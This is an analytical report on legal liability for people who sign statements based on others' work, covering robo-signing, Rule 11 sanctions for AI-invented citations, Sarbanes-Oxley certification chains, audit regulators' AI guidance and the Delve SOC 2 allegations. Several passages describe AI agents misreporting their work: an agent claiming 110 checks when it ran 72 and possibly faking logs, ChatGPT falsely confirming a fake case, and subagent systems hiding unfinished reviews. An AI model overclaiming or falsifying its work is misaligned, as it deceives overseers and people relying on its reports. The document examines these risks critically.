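As of early December 2026, no published False Claims Act case appears to have depended on an AI agent's false report, so everything in this section is inferred from older cases about people and simpler programs.

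### When the signer is innocent

If everyone at the contractor honestly believed the agent, the government can still sue for breach of contract. The LOGZONE agreement also released claims for payment by mistake and unjust enrichment, and neither requires proof that the company knew anything was false. But under any of these claims, the government can recover only what it lost or overpaid, without tripling or penalties. If the loss on the $1.2 million contract was 10% of the price, the contractor would owe $120,000, compared with at least $703,392 if the signer had been reckless. If the government cannot prove any loss, it may recover almost nothing.

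The government has other remedies, such as ending the contract or declining to renew it, and the LOGZONE agreement preserved federal agencies' power to suspend the company or bar it from future work. For a small supplier that depends on the Pentagon, losing future contracts may be worse than making a partial repayment. But the government can use these powers only after it discovers the false score, and it has fewer ways to do that while outside assessments are suspended.

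There is a good argument for exempting honest companies from the Act. Triple damages are meant for people who cheat the government or don't care whether they do, and a contractor misled by its own software is closer to a victim. But as Ayres and Balkin warned, a defence of honest ignorance becomes available more often as companies hand more of the checking to agents, because fewer employees are in a position to know the truth.

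Honest belief may also become harder to claim over time. A company that has caught its agent overclaiming once cannot plausibly claim surprise the second time, and the annual affirmation requires an official to reconsider the question. But this effect depends on somebody catching the first overclaim, and a company that never checks its agent's work can remain honestly mistaken for years.

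## Signatures on court papers, from foreclosure affidavits to AI-written briefs

In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. It can avoid a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee says from personal knowledge what the borrower owes. After the housing crash, mortgage companies needed so many affidavits that their employees swore to the contents of files they had never opened. This practice became known as robo-signing.

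### Robo-signing

Jeffrey Stephan led a document team at the mortgage company GMAC, later renamed Ally. According to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*, his job was to review 10,000 foreclosure cases a month, and he admitted in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) that he had never read the paperwork. At that volume, a full-time employee has about one minute for each case. In another case, a manager testified that one management team produced about 18,000 documents a month.

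*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, a transcript from a Maine foreclosure case, records that Stephan had already testified in other cases, so GMAC had earlier chances to learn how he worked. The judge found that Fannie Mae, the lender, had filed Stephan's affidavit in bad faith, and ordered it to pay some of the homeowner's legal costs.

GMAC apologised for what it called a "procedural error". Its statement, which appears in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, said that its review had found no wrong loan balances and no invalid mortgages, but that employees had signed without a notary present and without direct personal knowledge of everything they swore to. GMAC defended its claims about the loans but conceded that its claims about the work done were false. Many of the borrowers probably did owe the money, but a judge who orders a foreclosure without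 a trial relies on someone having looked at the file, and nobody could tell from the affidavits which balances were wrong.

In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general (HUD, *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement*, 2012). The servicers were Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally (Justice Department, *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*). About $20 billion was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed, and only $1.5 billion was for cash payments to people who had already lost their homes. The settlement also covered other loan servicing abuses, so the $25 billion was not for the false affidavits alone.

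The signers rarely faced penalties. Stephan does not appear to have been charged. The best-known exception is Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, a document company where staff forged signatures on mortgage papers. A federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison in 2013, but she was the executive who organised the work.

It was reasonable for the companies to bear most of the cost, because they had set a workload that made honest review impossible. A company that asks one officer to approve everything its AI agents produce could easily create the same problem.

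### Rule 11 and the reasonable inquiry

Lawyers rarely have personal knowledge of what they tell a court, so Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure holds them to a standard of reasonable inquiry. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every motion and brief in a federal civil case. The signer certifies, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation.

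Courts judge that inquiry objectively, by what a reasonable lawyer would have done. An honest but careless signer therefore breaks Rule 11 but would usually escape liability under the False Claims Act, which requires at least reckless disregard. The difference is easier to accept because Rule 11 penalties are usually far smaller than the Act's triple damages.

Circumstances can excuse a limited inquiry. The committee that drafted the modern rule in 1983 listed some of them, including how much time the signer had, whether they had to rely on a client for the facts, and whether they depended on another lawyer. In a 1989 case, however, the Supreme Court held that a signer could not leave the inquiry to a trusted subordinate or partner.

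In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Court applied the test to factual claims. A publisher of trade directories had accused a competitor of copying its listings, citing ten errors that it said it had planted in its own directory and that also appeared in the competitor's. A judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no errors. The Court upheld a sanction of about $13,900 against the publisher, which had signed the papers along with its lawyers. The publisher's good faith was no defence, because it could have found the mistake as easily as the clerk did.

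A judge can reprimand a lawyer who breaks the rule, order training, impose a fine or make the lawyer pay the other side's fees. The sanction may be no harsher than needed to deter the lawyer and others from repeating the conduct. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility. If the other side asks for sanctions, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw the paper without penalty.

That grace period does not apply when a judge raises the problem unprompted, as judges often do with invented cases. Because signers lose that protection, the federal appeals court in New York requires proof that the signer acted in bad faith before a judge can impose Rule 11 sanctions this way.

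### Mata v. Avianca

AI models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations, and lawyers have repeatedly cited them in court filings. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York injury suit against an airline. One lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without checking the decisions it cited. At least six did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

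One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, ChatGPT answered that the case existed and could be found in legal databases. This resembles an overclaim, because a user asked for verification and got a false assurance. That assurance gave the lawyers little protection.

Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge found bad faith in their "acts of conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements after others had raised the problem. He also required them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

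### Signing another lawyer's work

Most compliance officers who sign an agent's report will not have run the agent themselves. They are more like a lawyer who signs a colleague's brief. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered the signatures of five lawyers in *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT, and nobody had checked the citations before filing. The court held that all five had violated Rule 11(b) by signing.

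The court assigned the five lawyers different degrees of blame. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that it fined the lawyer who took responsibility for the errors $5,000, revoked his permission to appear in the court and ordered him to report himself to disciplinary authorities. It fined two lawyers at another firm $3,000 each and required one of them to certify that the firm had procedures to prevent a repeat. It fined the local lawyer on the team $1,000 and released the fifth lawyer without further sanction.

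Out-of-town lawyers often need a local lawyer to join them in a case, who may do little beyond signing. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal judge in Mississippi decided in June 2026, lawyers on both sides had filed papers citing cases invented by AI. The local lawyers had neither drafted nor reviewed the papers, according to Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*. The judge fined each local lawyer $1,000, removed all four lawyers from the case and cancelled the trial, as Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* recounts. One of the lawyers had ignored their firm's policy of verifying all research.

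A Delaware magistrate judge was more forgiving in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he had broken professional conduct rules but sanctioned only the other two lawyers.

Under these rulings, relying on a colleague can reduce the penalty but is not a defence, though lawyers still raise it as one. In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group*, a False Claims Act case, a lawyer filed a colleague's brief without checking the citations because there was "no reason to know or suspect" that they were false. Hogan Lovells' *Avoid the "false claims" of AI hallucinations when litigating FCA matters* uses this as an example of what to avoid, and advises lawyers to check every citation whether or not they suspect that a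 colleague used AI. Lack of suspicion is not enough under Rule 11, since checking citations is routine and anyone with a legal database can do it.

### When the tool is supposed to be reliable

So far, neither using AI from a trusted legal publisher nor having a second tool check the first one's work has worked as an excuse for lawyers. In *United States of America v. John C. Farris*, a Sixth Circuit criminal appeal from April 2026, a defence lawyer drafted a brief with CoCounsel, an AI product from the publisher of Westlaw, and did not verify it. The court removed the lawyer from the case and warned that the risk of errors remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor the tool.

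A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites, supports that warning. It found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they looked up real documents before answering. Those tools have probably improved since, but a lawyer who signs today needs to know the current version's error rate, and few customers do.

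In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a draft brief and then used other AI tools to check it for errors. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were invented. The state appeals court fined him $10,000 under California's rules and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite. An AI check might reasonably be part of an inquiry if the tool looked up each case and the lawyer could see the result. But the lawyer in *Noland* relied on one unverified statement to confirm another, and a signer who asks an agent "did you really check all 110?" similarly relies on the agent's word.

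### Why candour affects the fine

Sanctions for similar mistakes vary widely, partly because judges also consider how lawyers respond once the error is found. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-written brief and for not being forthcoming when asked about it. The court thought a franker answer would probably have led to a lighter sanction.

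The most expensive American case as of October 2026 was *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, where fines and the other side's legal fees came to $110,204. The lawyers deleted some invented cases but kept the arguments those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon case, in which a firm avoided sanctions after it promptly admitted to two invented citations and took corrective steps.

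Sanctions can also harm clients. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York judge imposed "case-ending sanctions" after a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). The lawyer's client lost the case by default. Courts can justify this by pointing out that the client chose the lawyer, but most clients cannot check legal citations, just as customers cannot read a supplier's execution log.

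### Ayinde and declarations about AI in England

England has no direct equivalent of Rule 11, but its lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court heard two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a homelessness claim against a council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 cases they cited did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research.

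The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions about her supervision remained open. The court added that contempt requires more than carelessness, such as knowing that a citation is false. Under English law, a dishonest signer therefore risks a serious criminal sanction, while a careless one mostly faces professional discipline or costs orders. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* quotes Dame Victoria Sharp, who led the court, as writing that lawyers must use AI with "an appropriate degree of oversight".

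The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, then considered whether people should have to tell courts about their use of AI. In its final report of October 2026, it recommended against a general requirement for lawyers to declare AI use in their arguments. Lawyers would stay responsible for accuracy under their existing duties and would not have to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

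The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), recommends stricter rules for witnesses. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), experts could use AI for substance but would have to disclose enough about it for the other side to test their evidence. The report exempts help such as transcription and spell-checking. The committee that writes the court rules has not yet adopted these recommendations.

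The difference in treatment makes sense because anyone can look up a legal citation, but not what a witness remembers. A declaration that a lawyer used AI to find a citation therefore adds little. If software supplies the details of a witness's statement and the witness signs it, the court receives a sworn claim of personal knowledge that the signer does not have, as it did with Stephan's affidavits.

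The declaration for witnesses may still be hard to sign honestly. In Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers said that even routine preparation and research could count as influence. A witness who reads an AI summary of old emails before giving a statement may not know whether the summary affected their memory.

### California's law on AI-written police reports

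Some police departments use software that turns body camera audio into a first draft of a report, which the officer then reviews and finalises. California's *SB 524*, passed in October 2025, requires every police agency to have a policy that any report written wholly or partly with AI must identify each program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."

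The officer who prepared the report must also sign it, verifying both that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct. Unlike a compliance officer, a police officer was usually present at the events, so they can check the draft against their memory as well as the video.

SB 524 also requires the agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program used. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, says this lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which came from the software.

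Keeping the draft gives a court evidence about the review itself, which Rule 11 does not. If the final report repeats a false sentence from the draft that the video plainly contradicts, the officer probably did not review it carefully. But as with the FDA's review rule, a correct draft left unchanged is no evidence either way. A first draft also shows much less than an execution log would. If a compliance agent wrote "all 110 requirements verified" in its first draft, that draft would not reveal that the agent had checked only 72.

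### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, notes that *Mata* was meant as a cautionary tale and that federal courts have seen an "alarming rise" since. The most widely used count is the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions worldwide that found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and Vaquill (2026) recorded the database's size at different times, so its growth can be estimated.

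| Date | Cases in database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database grew no faster in the summer of 2026 than in the spring. This might be the first sign that the problem is levelling off, or it might reflect how quickly one person can add cases. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are American, and more than half of those involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

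These numbers cannot show that sanctions have failed to deter anyone. Far more lawyers use AI now than in 2023, and opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases. The error rate may have fallen if AI-assisted briefs increased faster than errors, but nobody knows how many such briefs lawyers file.

Modest fines are probably part of the explanation. Among the American lawyer cases with a recorded sum, the median was $3,000, and many other cases ended with a warning. A larger problem is that a fine deters only people who think they might be making the mistake. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a lawyer who had published an article about the danger of using AI without verification before two courts sanctioned her over AI-invented citations.

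Courts have begun to ask for more specific promises. One state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, UNC Law Library reports, and the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one sanctioned firm. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certification from all lawyers but decided against it. A separate certificate may remind a busy lawyer to check, and it makes a later excuse harder to believe. But someone can also sign it without checking, or have an agent fill it in.

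Invented citations should be among the easiest false statements to deter, because the other side has a strong incentive to look them up and can do so in minutes. An agent's false claim to have completed a review is much harder to catch, since the party relying on it usually never sees the log. If lawyers are still careless when an opponent will almost certainly check their citations, a small chance of a government audit is unlikely to make compliance officers careful.

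### The 110 requirements under a reasonable-inquiry test

Rule 11's test would change the outcome for the officer who signed for 110 requirements when the agent had checked 72, although the rule does not apply to a score filed with the Pentagon. Sincere belief in the report would no longer protect the officer. A court would ask what a reasonable officer would have done in the time available, given what people in the industry knew about agents' false reports. It would probably conclude that the officer should have checked the log or the evidence for a few requirements. Relying on the compliance lead might reduce the penalty, as it did for the second-tier signers in *Lexos*, but only if the officer had some reason to think the lead had checked. The test would also protect a careful officer. If the agent had faked convincing log entries and evidence files for the 38 missing checks, an officer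 who sampled them and found nothing wrong might have made a reasonable inquiry and still signed a false score.

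## Executives who certify accounts on the word of others

American law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive of a large public company cannot check the accounts as thoroughly as a lawyer can check the cases cited in a colleague's brief before signing it, because the accounts summarise millions of transactions that other people recorded. Even so, the requirement makes it difficult for the two officers to disclaim knowledge of what their company reports, as *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a memo by the law firm Carter Ledyard, points out.

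### What the two officers certify

Section 302 of the Act requires each officer to certify, in every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it. They must also certify that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and the financial statements fairly present the company's position.

The rest of the certificate is mostly about internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment. The officers accept responsibility for these controls and certify that they have evaluated their effectiveness. They also certify that they have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in them.

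The phrase about the officer's knowledge qualifies the claims about the accounts but not the claims about the officer's own work. A finance chief who believes false figures can therefore truthfully sign the claims about the accounts. But a finance chief who certifies an evaluation that never took place has made a false statement, even if every figure is right.

Section 906 requires a second certificate, in which the officers state that the report fully complies with the securities reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. The maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so "willfully". Both offences require knowledge, so recklessness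 is not enough. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, as it does under the False Claims Act, but only if the officer believed that a problem was highly probable.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, enforces Section 302 in civil cases, and the section carries no prison term of its own. Carter Ledyard notes that the SEC can use a false certificate as evidence that someone is unfit to be an officer of a public company.

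An honest officer can still lose money under section 304. If a company must restate its accounts because of misconduct, the two officers must repay the bonuses and share profits they received in the year after the false report came out. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the misconduct need not be their own. Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

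### How one false "tested" reaches the top

The Act leaves officers to decide how to check whether their controls work. Many large companies use a chain of internal certificates, known as sub-certifications. The process owner, the employee responsible for a process such as paying suppliers, signs first to certify that the controls on it work. A divisional finance head collects those certificates and signs for the division. The head-office controller then collects the divisions' certificates, and the chief executive and chief financial officer sign last.

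Suppose a manufacturer has eight divisions with 12 process owners each. One of its controls requires a second employee to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, because fraudsters often try to divert payments to a new account. Every quarter an analyst is supposed to check 25 such changes for the second approval. This quarter the analyst checks ten and writes "25 tested, no exceptions". The process owner copies that into a sub-certification. The divisional head signs a statement that all 12 owners reported no exceptions, and the controller tells the finance chief that all 96 did.

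The statements become more accurate as they move up the chain because they come to describe the certificates received instead of the bank details. The divisional head received 12 clean certificates, and the controller received 96, as each of them states. The original claim about the bank details was false, but nothing in the report that reaches the finance chief would prompt anyone to ask about the other 15 changes.

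How far each person may rely on the one below depends mainly on what they could have checked. The process owner can ask the analyst for the 25 approvals and has little excuse for copying the result unread. The divisional head cannot repeat 12 sets of tests but can sample a few. The finance chief has to rely almost entirely on other people. Section 302 allows for this, because officers certify that they designed the controls so that others would report material information to them. An officer who heard of no problems this quarter has a good defence if the system they built regularly brought problems to light, and a weaker one if they collected 96 signatures from people nobody ever questions.

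Section 302 does not cover the analyst. Carter Ledyard explains that it applies only to chief executives and chief financial officers, not to the employees who give them sub-certifications. Those employees can still lose their jobs, and another part of securities law bars anyone from knowingly falsifying a company's books or circumventing its accounting controls.

Even a very honest workforce will produce some false certificates. If each of the 96 process owners has an independent 1% chance of passing on a false result in a given quarter, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%. A finance chief who did this calculation would expect a false sub-certification in most quarters. But that expectation does not meet section 906's knowledge requirement, because he or she still would not know which certificate was false or whether it affected the accounts.

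### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, who founded the HealthSouth chain of rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The fraud at HealthSouth came to $2.7 billion, according to CNN/Money (2005), and five former finance chiefs testified against him. They were among 15 former executives who had pleaded guilty, PBS reported. On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy of all 36 charges.

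The trial was about what Scrushy knew. His defence was that subordinates had committed the fraud to get rich and then turned on him to save themselves. The judge read out a statement in which the jurors said the government's case lacked substantial evidence and its witnesses lacked credibility (American Medical News, 2005).

The certification charge against Scrushy failed along with the rest. Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, said that if the jury had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, a false certification would have been "the next logical step". Scrushy's signature on the certificate was not evidence of what he knew when he signed.

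Scrushy's acquittal is only one verdict, so it is weak evidence about the Act. Some observers thought he had benefited from a sympathetic jury in his home town. Charna Sherman, a defence lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2005), partly agreed but still considered the verdict a blow to Sarbanes-Oxley. Weston Smith, one of the five finance chiefs under Scrushy, had already pleaded guilty to false certification among other crimes. Scrushy did worse in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. He settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007, and in 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a shareholders' suit.

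It gets harder to prove that an officer knew the accounts were false with each person who relays information to that officer. People tend to pass bad news upwards in conversation, and the witnesses to those conversations are often accomplices who have made deals with prosecutors, as at HealthSouth. Sub-certifications can make proof harder still, because the officer can produce signed assurances that everything was in order.

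### An evaluation that did not happen

The SEC's task is easier when it can challenge what officers certified about their own work. In July 2014 it announced a settlement with Edward Cummings, the former finance chief of QSGI, a computer equipment company in Florida. QSGI had stated in its annual report for 2008 that its chief executive, Marc Sherman, took part in assessing the internal controls, but according to the SEC he did not. The SEC also found that Cummings certified he had told the auditors about every significant weakness, although he had withheld problems with the inventory controls in Minnesota. Without admitting or denying the findings, Cummings agreed to a $23,000 penalty and a five-year bar from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC brought a separate case against Sherman.

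The claim about Sherman is close to an overclaim, because it named him as a reviewer when he had not done the review. But the case is a poor guide to how the SEC would treat a merely careless officer, because Cummings knew about the inventory problems and the SEC also found that he had helped manipulate the timing of entries in the company's books.

### Agents at the bottom and in the middle

If an agent did the analyst's job at the manufacturer, "25 tested, no exceptions" would be reported upwards in the same way, but the errors would be less independent. Ninety-six analysts are unlikely to skip the same kind of test in the same quarter, whereas a single model used for every process may cut short the longest tests in all eight divisions. Incomplete testing on that scale is much more likely to affect the accounts than one analyst's 15 unchecked changes.

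An agent can also take the divisional head's place in the chain, assigning tests to subagents and summarising their results, but this adds some ways to go wrong. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms by the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes several. The model that coordinates the others may invent conclusions and attribute them to components that never reached them. Small errors can grow as one component after another processes them, and information can become distorted even if every component works as it should. The delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues is consistent with this, since agents with subagents finished more reviews but were less likely to disclose a gap when they left a review unfinished.

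In one of the FRC's examples, which could have come from a Sarbanes-Oxley programme, an AI tool checks controls one at a time against set criteria and adds up the results. Nobody has told it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, so the overall conclusion may be too favourable even if each finding is right.

### What audit regulators have said

The FRC published its guidance on 30 March 2026 and described it as the first from any audit regulator in the world, in FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). It wrote the guidance for auditors and not for executives, but auditors test many of the same controls that executives certify. (What outside auditors owe to the people who rely on their reports is a separate question.)

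The FRC expects a competent person to review an AI tool's output, if necessary by reading the source material and forming an independent view. It leaves the amount of review to professional judgement, and a tool that has done well in testing may need less. It also accepts that a firm might tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the new procedure reduces the overall risk of a bad audit. This is sensible for a tool that examines every transaction and misjudges a few, because it may do better than a person who samples 25, but the comparison is meaningless if the tool falsely reported examining them.

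The FRC suggests that AI tools could help auditors interpret results by showing the chain of thought behind an output and the information the tools considered. A chain of thought is more text from the same model, so it is weaker evidence of completed work than a log that other software recorded.

American regulators have published less. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee auditors, addressed electronic evidence in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Paragraph .10A covers information that a company receives from outsiders and gives to its auditor, such as purchase orders. The auditor must test whether the company modified the information, or test the company's controls over receiving and processing it. If an agent extracts figures from purchase orders before the auditor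 sees them, the auditor would presumably have to test what the agent did.

In November 2025 Christina Ho, a PCAOB member, said the board had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear principles on validating and documenting AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). According to the law firm King & Spalding, George Botic, then acting chair, warned that AI could make fraud easier and erode auditors' scepticism.

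A year later, the guidance is still only a plan. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists future staff guidance on the use of "super intelligence", the term that the board, like the FDA, has adopted for AI. The guidance would cover the use of AI by companies in financial reporting and by auditors. The board also created an enforcement unit in November 2026 to assess the risks of AI in public company audits (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*). Its current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The SEC does not appear to have issued any statement on AI-generated audit evidence. For now, existing standards largely govern AI tools, as the accountants' society CalCPA notes.

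### Better records, fewer witnesses

Automation could shorten the manufacturer's chain. If agents tested all the controls and stored their logs in one place, the finance chief's staff could go straight from the summary to the record of any test, without going through people who mostly collect signatures. An agent could also check every change of bank details instead of 25. Logs are also harder to discredit than the testimony of accomplices. The jury at Scrushy's trial had to decide whether to believe five men with reasons to lie, and might have reached a different verdict if a log had recorded him opening the failed test results.

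The main objection is that automation removes the analyst who knew about the 15 skipped tests and might have owned up, complained about the workload, refused to sign next quarter or gone to the SEC. Staff who no longer do the tests may also lose the ability to recognise a suspicious result. The FRC mentions this loss of expertise as a risk to audit firms but leaves it outside the scope of its guidance.

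Responsibility can also be spread too thin to have any effect. In a June 2026 speech (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*), Logothetis recalled the criticism that responsibility at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had become too spread out. If agents replace most of the people at the bottom of the chain, each remaining employee will sign for more work they never saw.

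Automation probably makes a skipped test easier to prove but less likely to come to light. A company could get the better record and still have someone who knows the truth if it made a named employee compare a sample of the agents' reports with their logs. That employee would also need the power to stop the certificate. Logothetis described allegations that the audit firm for Adelphia, another company in an early-2000s scandal, flagged the client as risky and assigned a special review partner, but that the review was not an effective check on the final result. Companies that automate mainly to save money have little incentive to give an employee the job of checking the agents' reports.

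### The officer who signed for 110 requirements

In the 110-requirement example, the officer relies on the compliance lead, who relies on the agent. Sarbanes-Oxley does not govern a CMMC affirmation, but its two certificates would lead to different results. Under a rule like section 906, an officer who believed the agent's report would be safe, because nobody could prove that the officer knew about the 38 missing checks. Under a rule like section 302, the officer would also have to certify, without any qualification about knowledge, that the company had evaluated its controls. That statement would be hard to defend when nobody had checked 38 of them. The officer's best defence would be a process that should have exposed the gap, such as requiring the lead to match every "Met" to an entry in the execution log. The contractor had no such process, so the lead could pass on the agent's claim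 unchecked, and the officer had only that claim to rely on.

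## Audit reports and certificates that outsiders rely on

Companies often pay an outsider to examine their work and sign a report, so that customers will trust them to protect data or sell safe products. The outsider's signature gives customers more assurance than the company's own only if the outsider has examined the work. Customers of Delve, an American start-up, allegedly received security audits that nobody had properly carried out. In an older European case, a French company filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while a German certifier kept approving its quality system.

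### What a SOC 2 report is and who may sign it

A SOC 2 report describes the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data and gives an accountant's opinion on them. It can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. A payroll processor can show the same report to every client instead of letting each one inspect its systems.

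In the United States, only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a SOC 2 report. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that state law requires this, and that the report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The report is an attestation, not a certification, so readers learn very little from a "SOC 2 certified" badge, and two companies with the badge may have had quite different controls tested.

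The company writes a description of its system and signs an assertion that the description is accurate. The auditor designs the tests, records the results and writes the opinion. If the company or its software vendor also writes the test results, the report is a self-assessment, even if an accountant signs it.

Dozens of vendors now sell software that gathers evidence for these audits. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that most are not CPA firms and so cannot attest to anything themselves. Some therefore refer their customers to audit firms, which can threaten the auditor's independence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* gives examples, such as a vendor that sets the audit fee or the deadline, or supplies so many referrals that the audit firm cannot risk offending it. An auditor who can't reduce a serious threat to an acceptable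 level must turn down the work. Promising customers a "100% pass rate" may also break the profession's rules, even if the vendor makes the promise.

### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025. They promised that AI agents would collect evidence and write reports, making companies compliant in days. In late December an anonymous email warned hundreds of customers that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public. In March 2026 an anonymous customer published an analysis of the leaked files, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026).

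DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without real testing. Delve also allegedly supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. It allegedly recorded that employees at DeepDelver's company had done the required training and secured their laptops when some had not.

The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports gave the same test results, which recorded no security incidents, significant changes in staff roles or departing customers at any of the companies during the period under review. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word every time. Some reports contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system.

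The 493 figure has had the most attention but is the weaker evidence. The sentence comes from the description of each company's controls, and companies that adopt the same template will describe their controls in the same words. The identical test results are much harder to explain. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers in the period, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000.

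However, the leaked files were drafts. The results could have been placeholders that the auditors replaced before signing, although DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed the same text. Comparing the final reports with the auditors' working papers would show which happened.

### Delve's denials and the role of AI

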